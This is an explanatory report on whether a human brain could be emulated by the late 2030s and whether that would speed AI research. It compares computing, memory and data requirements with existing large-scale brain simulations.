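# Brain emulation as a route to faster AI progress: could a human brain be simulated by the late 2030s?

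## What is claimed and the terms it uses

Brain emulation means running a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings in enough detail to behave as the brain would. Nobody has yet done this faithfully for any animal. Some people argue that a computer could emulate a human brain by the late 2030s, even if language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) stopped improving, and that doing so would speed up AI research.

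Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, trace the idea of brain emulation to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brains piece by piece with artificial parts. They credit Ralph Merkle with the first careful analysis, a 1989 report that expected a complete map of the human brain's connections within a few decades. Their own roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and researchers still use its definitions and early estimates of computing power.

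### The three parts of the claim

The claim has three parts. The first is that a useful emulation of a human brain is feasible by the end of 2039. The second is that this date holds even if language models stop scaling, which in its simplest sense means that they no longer get much better when developers train them with more computing power and data. The third is that such an emulation would speed up AI research.

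Different people make different parts of the claim. Alex Wissner-Gross, co-founder of the startup Eon Systems, gives the earliest date. In March 2026 he said that "mind migration to the cloud" was 5 to 10 years away, or between 2031 and 2036, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). His company was raising money at the time and plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports. Researchers with less of a commercial stake tend to give later dates. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), for example, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date.

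The neuroscientist Randal Koene links emulation to language models in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024). He starts from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the 2020s are a decade of one-time gains, because spending on computing cannot keep multiplying and chips can be specialised for AI only once. Aschenbrenner held that if those gains do not produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can), progress afterwards will be slow. Koene adds that developers would then need new ideas about how to build AI, that these may well have to come from the brain, and that anyone who wants to hedge should work on emulation now. This is a reason to want an emulation, but Koene's argument includes no date and no evidence that one is feasible, since a stall in language models would not make brain tissue easier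 to scan.

Any part of the claim can be true while another is false. An emulation could run in 2038 but have little effect on AI research because it costs far more per hour of thought than a person or an AI system does. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, predicts costs that high whenever emulation arrives. Emulation could also arrive on time only because AI systems designed the experiments and analysed the data, in which case progress would not have been independent of language models. Finally, brain research might speed up AI in the 2030s even if no human emulation existed in 2039. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that nobody can reach a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which AI developers can use.

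### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives signals from other neurons through branching fibres called dendrites. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down another fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at tiny junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, depending on the type of synapse. Synapses also vary in how strongly they affect the receiving neuron. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses.

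Brains learn largely by changing their synapses, a process called plasticity. Short-term changes in a synapse's strength after activity last a few seconds at most. Lasting changes in strength develop over minutes to hours, and neurons form new synapses and prune old ones over days to weeks. The update rules describe how a neuron and its synapses change with activity over minutes to weeks. Language models have no close equivalent in ordinary use, because their connection strengths are fixed after training, whereas a brain keeps learning as it runs. Other factors also alter how neurons behave, including hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and neuromodulators such as dopamine, which shift the responses of many neurons together.

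A human brain holds about 86 billion neurons in roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres. Nobody has counted its synapses, but estimates usually fall between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number at 100 trillion or more. The LessWrong memo uses 170 trillion, or about 2,000 per neuron. Schons implies 3,000 to 6,000 per neuron, or 260 to 520 trillion in total. These differences matter because synapses account for most of the data an emulation has to store and most of the arithmetic it has to do.

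| Animal | Neurons | How many times more a human has |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 285 million |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 600,000 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1,200 |
| Human | about 86 billion | – |

The ratio is different when measured by volume. A mouse brain takes up about half a cubic centimetre, and a human brain is about 2,400 times larger. The volume of tissue determines how long a microscope needs to image it.

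### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "simulation" from "emulation", though people often use the words interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biological detail.

Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary isn't enough for this because it holds far less information than the writer's brain.

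More recording would narrow the gap but not close it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a record of everything a person sees, hears and does in a lifetime would take less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a figure of 100 bits per synapse, at which the wiring of one brain comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, about 85 times as much. So no recording of behaviour could determine the wiring. The comparison does not show how much of that wiring a person's useful behaviour depends on.

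The distinction also has a mathematical form. Let a brain have a state *x*, which changes from one moment to the next according to a rule *f* and the inputs *I* it receives, and let a second rule *g* turn the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if, in addition, *F* is the same as the brain's rule *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. The diary model might simulate the brain on familiar questions, but it cannot emulate the brain.

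Even a very good emulation would fail a standard that required it to match the original brain exactly. Networks of as few as three neurons can be chaotic, in which case tiny initial differences grow until the two systems no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulated person who met this standard would eventually say different things from the original, though still things the original could well have said.

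The largest assumption in the phrase "at a chosen level of detail" is that, below some level, the brain's details can be replaced by a simpler description. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation and say that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without it. A computer can imitate an older computer without modelling the currents in its chips, because the logic does not depend on the fine electrical detail. In turbulent water, by contrast, small eddies alter the large ones. If brains do have such a level, it may be the synapse or the concentrations of chemicals inside it. Nobody yet knows where the level lies, and the computing power an emulation needs depends heavily on the answer.

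A project's name is a poor guide to the kind of model it will produce. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), for instance, aims to build a predictive model of the human brain from MRI scans and magnetic recordings taken outside the head while volunteers watch and describe scenes. These methods do not record single neurons separately, so the result will be a simulation in the strict sense, though it may prove valuable to medicine. Experts also use the terms inconsistently. Schons calls language models successful brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), but in his 2026 essay he writes that they are not brain simulators, because their architecture is too different.

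### Three grades of usefulness

Whether an emulation is useful depends on how long it goes on behaving sensibly, and on whose brain it is.

A *frozen generic emulation* is the least ambitious grade. "Generic" means that it combines data from many brains and does not reproduce any particular person. "Frozen" means that its lasting connection strengths never change, so it could react to what it saw and heard but could not form new long-term memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects its behaviour to stay plausible for seconds or minutes. The nearest level in the 2008 roadmap is a "functional brain emulation", which must reproduce basic activity such as the patterns of sleep or waking. Most existing models, and most published estimates of what emulation requires, leave out plasticity and so fall into the frozen grade. Schons would not count these models as full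 emulations, because his list of the parts that any viable emulation must have includes wiring that changes with activity. No existing model has every part on his list.

A *generic emulation that learns* also has working update rules. Sandberg and Bostrom require this level to show the full range of normal human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn. It could in principle take up any profession, but someone would have to teach it. It is unclear what it would know at the start, because nobody knows what, if anything, a brain assembled from many people's data would remember.

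A *personal emulation* reproduces one individual, including that person's memories and skills. For AI research, the individual would be an expert in the field. The roadmap's practical test for this grade is whether the emulation can fill a social role, for example by doing all the tasks of a normal human job. The interviewer in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) adopted the same test to set aside questions of consciousness and personal identity, which have little bearing on whether the emulation can do the work.

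An emulated AI researcher would have to be of this last grade, and would also have to learn. A researcher spends weeks trying ideas, waiting for results and planning the next attempt based on why earlier ones failed, whereas a frozen emulation would forget what it was doing within minutes. Expertise lies in synapses shaped by years of study, so a generic emulation would lack it and would first need something like a school and university education. A frozen copy of an expert could be a partial exception if operators restarted it from the same saved state for every question and gave it written notes. It might give a few minutes of good advice each time, but this would be a poor substitute for sustained research.

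The requirement is lower if brain emulation speeds up AI progress by supplying ideas instead of workers. Koene's hedge is an example, because he wants to learn how the brain combines several different algorithms. AI developers could copy such a finding from a partial or frozen emulation.

Some forecasts are for different grades of emulation. Wissner-Gross predicts "mind migration", a form of personal emulation, in the early to mid 2030s. Schons expects the first human emulations in the late 2040s and thinks they will be generic. He regards the transfer of a whole identity as a further and more speculative step. The two forecasts therefore differ by more than the gap between their dates, because the earlier date is for the harder achievement.

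### What an emulation requires

Three things have to come together: wiring data, data on activity and learning, and computing power.

Wiring data come from dead tissue. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, slice it or swell it in a gel, and image it finely enough to show single synapses. Software then traces each neuron through the images. The resulting wiring map, or connectome, does not fully specify how the neurons behave. Ordinary electron microscopy shows their shapes but reveals little about the molecules that help determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires.

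Activity data have to come from living brains, recorded through electrodes or through microscopes that detect the glow of engineered neurons. Modellers need these recordings to set the adjustable numbers in their equations, and even one simple digital neuron has hundreds of them. Learning is even harder to observe. To derive the update rules directly, researchers would want to watch the same synapses across a whole brain for hours or days, but the methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue, so they can image it only once.

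Researchers have disagreed from early on about how serious this problem is. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed that emulation needs a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, but little understanding of the brain as a whole. In the MIRI interview, Koene objected that their Oxford work dealt almost exclusively with structure and did not explain how to work out those rules for an unfamiliar system. Later work favours his emphasis. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names the lack of experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

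The computer must hold the state of every neuron and synapse in memory and update it many times for each second of brain activity. It must also simulate at least a simple body and surroundings, since a brain without senses or muscles has nothing to respond to. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treats hardware, scanning and neuroscience as separate requirements, so the date of emulation depends on which is met last. He considers the neuroscience the hardest to forecast. Computing power is easier to quantify, because a first estimate needs little more than a count of neurons and synapses and a guess at how much arithmetic each takes.

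## Estimates of computing power from counting operations

The usual way to estimate how much computing power an emulation needs is to work out the cost of updating one model neuron and one model synapse, and then multiply each cost by the number of neurons or synapses in a human brain:

total = (neurons × cost per neuron) + (synapses × cost per synapse)

Computing power is measured here in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A computer that performs the number of operations per second a brain model requires can in principle run it in real time, so that one second of brain activity takes one second to compute. Estimates of the computing power required differ by many powers of ten because they depend on how much of the cell's biology the model includes. Estimates of the number of synapses also differ, by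 up to a factor of ten.

### What one neuron costs

The simplest model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps track of a single quantity, the voltage *V* across the cell's membrane. Incoming current *I* pushes the voltage up, and the voltage leaks back towards a resting value *V*₀ when the input stops. At every time step Δt the computer works out

V(t + Δt) = V(t) + (Δt/τ) × (V₀ − V(t) + R × I(t))

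where *R* is the membrane's resistance and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. If the voltage passes a threshold, the model neuron fires a spike and returns to rest. Each update takes about five operations.

More detailed models track more quantities. Eugene Izhikevich's 2003 model adds a second variable, for the cell's recovery after a spike. The Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane. A multi-compartment model divides the cell and its dendrites into sections, each with its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbouring sections.

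| Model of one neuron | Operations per millisecond | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons, without synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | 3,450 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 12 million | 1 × 10²¹ |

The first three figures come from Izhikevich's 2004 comparison, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce in their 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The last row scales up his Hodgkin–Huxley figure. The five-compartment figure comes from a separate count, so it is not five times the one above it. Shorter time steps raise all of these figures. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an Izhikevich neuron needs 10 to 40 operations per millisecond when modellers run it coarsely, but hundreds or thousands when they need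 accurate timing.

Models that need more computation do not always reproduce neurons' firing more realistically. In Izhikevich's comparison, his own model reproduced 21 features of real neurons' firing, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduced 19 and needed about ninety times as much computation. But Izhikevich's model leaves out the mechanism that produces the firing, including sodium channels, so it cannot show what happens when a drug blocks those channels.

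Molecular dynamics simulates individual atoms, in much finer detail than any of these models. Even on specialised supercomputers, these simulations usually cover billionths of a second, and at most a few millionths, whereas an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect molecular dynamics to help indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models.

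### Why the 2008 estimates span fifteen powers of ten

The roadmap sorts possible emulations into eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the Oxford workshop. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for each level by multiplying the number of elements to update, the operations needed to update each one, and the number of updates per second.

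| Level | Finest detail in the model | Things to update | Operations each | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Single neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Ion channels and currents | 10¹⁵ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10¹⁹ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
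| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Positions of protein complexes | 10²¹ | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |

People often quote the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, which covers levels 3 to 9. Levels 1 and 2, which treat whole brain regions as units, have no estimate. Level 10, which simulates single molecules, would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. The range therefore reflects the computing power needed for several very different models, rather than uncertainty about any one of them. It is still unclear which of these models would behave like a brain.

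In an informal poll, most people at the workshop expected level 4, 5 or 6 to be enough. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought early emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9. The estimates for levels 4 to 6 alone range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. If hardware prices fall as the roadmap assumes, going from level 4 to level 6 would take 25 to 45 years of progress.

Some of the roadmap's arithmetic is wrong. The inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed figure. An appendix gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons of 10,000 compartments each, but that is the number of operations per millisecond, so the correct figure is 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The same row lists the memory as 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, but its inputs give 1.12 × 10¹⁷, or 14 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the wrong memory figure as the top of the storage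 range. The corrections do not change the overall range of computing power, but they remove what looked like an impossible storage requirement.

### A worked count for a human brain

The 2025 report describes two scenarios. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments and the Tsodyks–Markram synapse model, in which each spike partly empties a synapse's store of transmitter, which then refills over the next second or so. The computer updates everything 10,000 times per second of simulated brain activity.

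Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, published the tables behind the count, and the LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes the costs from them. A neuron takes 3.45 million FLOP/s. A synapse takes about 8 operations per update, or 80,000 FLOP/s. For a whole brain this gives:

neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

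total: about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the total, so simplifying the neurons would reduce it by almost nothing. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers have studied the computing requirements of synapses far less than those of neurons, which makes the largest part of the estimate also the weakest. If the brain has 260 to 520 trillion synapses, as Schons's figures imply, the total rises to between 2.1 × 10¹⁹ and 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

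This is the computing power needed for an emulation whose synapses weaken with use and recover but never change permanently. Both scenarios also leave out neuromodulators and glia.

### From operations to chips

The memo converts the total into H100s, Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) that AI companies use in large numbers. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations per second at standard precision. Dividing 1.4 × 10¹⁹ by this gives 209,000 chips.

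Schons gives a figure of 20,000 GPUs for a human brain, about a tenth as many. A footnote to his essay gives the inputs as roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, so each chip would have to perform 500 trillion operations per second. An H100 can exceed that rate only in its tensor cores, circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers and reach nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second at lower precision. These circuits suit AI models, which consist mostly of such multiplications, but a brain model has to use the chip's slower general-purpose circuits because each neuron connects to very few others, in an irregular pattern. Schons assumes a chip speed 7.5 times higher and a slightly smaller total, by a factor of 1.4, which together explain the tenfold difference.

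The 2025 report has the same problem when it compares the detailed scenario with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that the AI company xAI built. The cluster's rated speed exceeds 10²⁰ FLOP/s, seven times what the scenario requires, but without tensor cores it reaches 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at standard precision, about half the requirement.

Memory requirements give a different chip count. At 16 bytes per synapse, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the model takes 34,000 chips. Schons's estimate of 20,000 chips is therefore reasonable for storing a brain, but too low for the arithmetic needed to simulate one.

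Moving the data is the hardest requirement to meet. If the program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, it has to read all 2.7 petabytes each time, or 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. An H100 reads about 3 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so running the emulation in real time would take 9 million chips. The 34,000 chips that can hold the model would run it about 270 times slower than real time, no matter how fast they do arithmetic. Reusing data close to the processor could reduce the number of chips. The memo assumes a tenfold reduction at best, and estimates that this kind of emulation would need 400,000 to 1 million H100s.

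### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Most of those updates are wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times per second on average, so at more than 99.9% of the time steps nothing arrives at a given synapse. What does change between spikes follows a simple curve. If *x* is the fraction of transmitter in store, then after a quiet interval Δ it becomes

x(t + Δ) = 1 − (1 − x(t)) × e^(−Δ/τ)

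where τ is now the time the store takes to refill. A clock-driven program follows this curve in thousands of small steps. An event-driven program leaves the synapse alone until the next spike and then uses the formula to jump straight to the current value. The memo counts about 100 operations for such a jump, three-quarters of them for calculating three exponentials. At one spike per second a synapse then costs 100 FLOP/s where it used to cost 80,000.

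The reduction for the whole brain is smaller because the neurons still need an update at every step. Their voltages change continuously, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no formula that would let the simulation skip steps. The synapses drop to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s while the neurons stay at 3.0 × 10¹⁷, so the total falls by a factor of 44. Even if the synapses needed no computation, the factor would be at most 47. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the total falls by "several orders of magnitude" in their detailed scenario, but these inputs give a reduction of less than two orders of magnitude for a human brain.

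The 2008 roadmap reached the opposite conclusion, that clock-driven and event-driven programs are about equally fast. The two sources start from different baselines. Sandberg and Bostrom took their formula for a clock-driven program from a 2007 review by Romain Brette and colleagues:

cost per second = c_U × N/Δt + c_P × F × N × p

Here *N* is the number of neurons, c_U the number of operations needed to update one, *F* the firing rate, *p* the number of synapses per neuron and c_P the number of operations needed to pass one spike through a synapse. This program already doesn't update synapses between spikes. With c_U at 345 operations, c_P at 100 and one spike per second, the formula gives 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is the reduced total above. So the factor of 44 comes from removing unnecessary operations that the 2025 count had included. NEST, an established brain simulator, already updates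 such synapses only when spikes occur.

In practice the gain will probably be smaller still. The synapses of one neuron are scattered across the computer's memory, and GPUs are slow at fetching scattered data. As a result, event-driven synapses in single-chip tests needed about three times as much computing power as the arithmetic alone would require. Across tens of thousands of chips, spikes would also have to travel between machines, and nobody has published a measurement at that scale. According to the memo, the saving could be 10 to 50 times, though the lower end is easier to defend. Intel's Hala Point, a system built from chips designed for event-driven work, holds 128 billion synapses, about 1/1,300 as many as a human brain.

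### Why memory becomes the limit

A synapse that does nothing for a second needs no arithmetic in that second, but the computer still has to store it. Event-driven updating therefore reduces arithmetic and data movement without reducing the amount of memory needed. Hardware trends make the memory problem worse. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, and find that computing speed grew about 42,400-fold while memory grew 540-fold.

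The memo estimates that an emulation that learns would need as much memory as 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. Such an emulation must store more about each synapse, such as its recent activity and calcium level, which doubles the storage to 32 bytes per synapse, or about 5 petabytes in total. Storing numbers at half precision reduces this to 3.5 petabytes. The two lower cases also delete the weakest synapses, on the grounds that most synapses are weak and a few strong ones have much of the effect.

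An AI model wrote most of the memo's appendices, so the arithmetic needs checking. At 80 gigabytes per chip the numbers come out somewhat higher:

| Case | Memory | H100-equivalents in the memo | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synapses deleted | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | 44,000 |
| Some deleted | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Most deleted | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | 12,500 |

The appendix also mistakenly counts the gain from half precision twice. Half precision doubles a chip's speed to about 130 trillion operations per second, but the calculation both halves the number of operations and divides by the doubled speed. The arithmetic in the middle case requires about 9,000 chips, not 5,000, though memory remains the limit either way.

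The assumptions matter more than these errors. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing half or more of its synapses, and without removing them the estimate is 44,000 H100-equivalents. According to the memo, the numbers governing learning may also need full precision because they accumulate many tiny changes. That would raise the memory requirement to about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 H100s. With Schons's higher synapse counts, the estimate of 44,000 rises to between 67,000 and 134,000. A fair range for an emulation that learns at this level of detail is therefore about 40,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents, and the memo's central figure of 20,000 is optimistic.

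Even so, El Capitan, an existing supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and a rated speed of 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, while the memo's case without deletions requires 3.5 petabytes and 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its middle estimate of the event-driven saving. Real programs run well below rated speeds, and the largest human-scale run so far was 120 times slower than real time. But if five compartments per neuron are enough, raw computing power is not the obstacle to an emulation by 2039.

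### Matching the brain's abilities is a different question

People comparing the brain with computers often cite a much lower figure, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to perform the tasks a human brain performs, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed at under 10%.

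He used four methods. The first counts the signals that pass through synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The second takes a part of the brain whose function computers can already perform, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up from the computing power that the program needs. The third uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The fourth estimates how much neurons can compute from how much information they send one another.

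AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, quotes a similar conclusion, that a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity". This conclusion comes from comparing narrow AI tasks with narrow jobs in the brain.

None of this estimates how much computing power an emulation would need. A computer can multiply two four-digit numbers in a handful of operations, but an emulation of a person doing it in their head would have to compute every spike in every brain region for the minute or so it takes, including those behind slips and wandering attention. Carlsmith's number also depends on somebody having found efficient software for everything the brain does. Emulation is meant to avoid the need for that discovery by copying the brain's own mechanisms, but this takes more computing power, roughly a thousand times Carlsmith's figure in the memo's middle case.

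The roadmap's estimate for level 3 is also 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but the match is a coincidence. Level 3 models only the average activity of groups of neurons, which most workshop participants thought too coarse for an emulation.

### How much detail is enough

The main dispute about computing power concerns the dendrites, where most synapses are. An integrate-and-fire model neuron has a single voltage, so an input has the same effect wherever on the cell it arrives. In a real neuron the position matters. Dendrites have their own ion channels, and several synapses that are active close together can set off a local spike in one branch, which affects the cell more than the same synapses would if they were far apart.

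In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complicated this makes a neuron. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, how a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the rat cortex would respond to random inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors pass much more current when the surrounding membrane is already active, which makes them important for local spikes in dendrites.

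*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Albert Gidon and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from brain tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. The researchers found local spikes in the dendrites that were strongest when the input just reached the threshold and weakened as the input grew. In their computer model, a neuron with such dendrites could detect when exactly one of two inputs was active. A single integrate-and-fire neuron cannot do this, because two inputs together always push its voltage higher than one.

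Both results are evidence against using integrate-and-fire neurons to emulate the cortex, because these neurons leave out operations that real cells can carry out. The results are weaker evidence about how much a brain relies on those operations. The first study imitated a computer model with random inputs, and the second stimulated cells in slices of tissue, so neither shows what dendrites do while a person thinks.

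Simulating each neuron with a few compartments, rather than one or thousands, may be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review by Andreas Herz and colleagues, which concluded that such models can perform most of the computations known to matter biologically, except possibly some that depend on dendrites. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith for the view that two to five compartments are often enough, but add that highly detailed models could need hundreds.

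Modeling each neuron with more compartments could make arithmetic, rather than memory, the limit on the computer. Each extra compartment for all 86 billion neurons adds about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and event-driven shortcuts can't remove that work. Beyond roughly 100 compartments per neuron, the arithmetic would need more chips than the 44,000 that memory requires. At 500 compartments, it would need about 230,000. The average number of compartments could be well below 500, because about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are tiny cells with a few short dendrites. If only the remaining 17 billion neurons needed 500 compartments each, the arithmetic would need about 45,000 chips, about as many as memory does.

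Learning may also require chemical detail. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that a brain's moment-to-moment activity is robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but that learning is sensitive to small chemical changes. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories, and a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. The argument for robustness is weak, because a brain that survives losing some of its neurons might not survive a small error in all of them. The evidence of chemical sensitivity is a good reason to think that an emulation that learns has to include some of the chemistry at levels 6 and 7.

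That would probably take less computing power than the roadmap's table suggests. The table's figure is based on updating every molecule's concentration 10,000 times a second, but the changes in gene activity behind lasting memories take minutes to hours, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that a model of them could use longer time steps. If one update per second were enough, level 7 would need 10²² FLOP/s instead of 10²⁶. This is still about 8,000 times the memo's middle case, so the estimate depends heavily on whether a few quantities per synapse can stand in for thousands of proteins. Sandberg and Bostrom considered it likely that a handful would cover most of the learning effects that researchers have observed.

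Counting operations cannot settle how much detail an emulation needs. In his MIRI interview, Koene called finding an unfamiliar system's rules "fundamental" to this question, and he found that step missing from the 2008 roadmap. The roadmap does propose testing how much detail is needed by building one model at the finest possible resolution and then removing details until its behaviour changes. The first emulation would probably need more computing power than later ones, because its builders would not yet know what they could leave out. The test also requires a detailed model that already behaves like the real brain, and nobody has one for any animal.

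## What the largest brain simulations have shown

Several teams have used supercomputers to simulate networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. Their results show how much of a machine's rated speed a brain model can use in practice. Every human-scale run used very simple neurons and wiring generated from statistics, and none included plasticity. The table also lists a mouse cortex simulation, which is much smaller but has far more detailed neurons.

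| Model | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Source of wiring | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum | K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | Connection probabilities from anatomy | 578 |
| Human brain (Digital Twin Brain) | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | MRI scans of one person, plus statistics | 65 to 119 |
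| Human brain (CerebroSim) | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | MRI scans, plus statistics | Unknown |
| Mouse cortex | Fugaku | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Databases of cell types and connections | 32 |

### From the cerebellum to the whole brain

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps control movement and holds most of the brain's neurons. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes a model of it that used all 82,944 nodes (separate computers) of Japan's K supercomputer. The cerebellum is relatively easy to simulate. About 99% of the model's neurons are tiny granule cells, and the model has only 79 synapses per neuron on average, compared with 2,000 or more in a real human brain. Most of its connections are also short, so each node could simulate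 one square millimetre of tissue and exchange spikes mostly with the nodes simulating neighbouring squares.

For each pair of cell types, the researchers used anatomical studies to set the probability that two neurons connect, and the program drew connections at random. They tested the model on a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. The firing rates of its Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, varied over a range similar to that recorded in rabbits, cats, monkeys and mice. Other cells matched less well. The model's Golgi cells, for example, fired 0.1 times per second at rest, compared with 2 to 25 in recordings from rodents. The model also could not improve its eye movements with practice, because its synapses never changed. Even if they had, simulating an hour of practice would have taken 24 days.

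Researchers led from Fudan University in Shanghai later simulated a whole brain, the Digital Twin Brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that one second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about 7 times per second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times per second. The simulation ran several times faster than the one on the K computer, although it had nine times as many synapses.

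The model's wiring came from MRI scans of one of the authors. The scans divide the brain into about 24,000 small blocks called voxels. The amount of grey matter in a voxel determines how many neurons the model puts there, 3.6 million on average. A second type of scan, diffusion imaging, tracks how water moves along bundles of nerve fibres. This indicates how strongly any two voxels are linked, but not which way the signals travel. Within each voxel, the program connects neurons at random, using average figures for each cell type. The model therefore has about as many neurons as a human brain, but none of them corresponds to a particular neuron in the author's brain.

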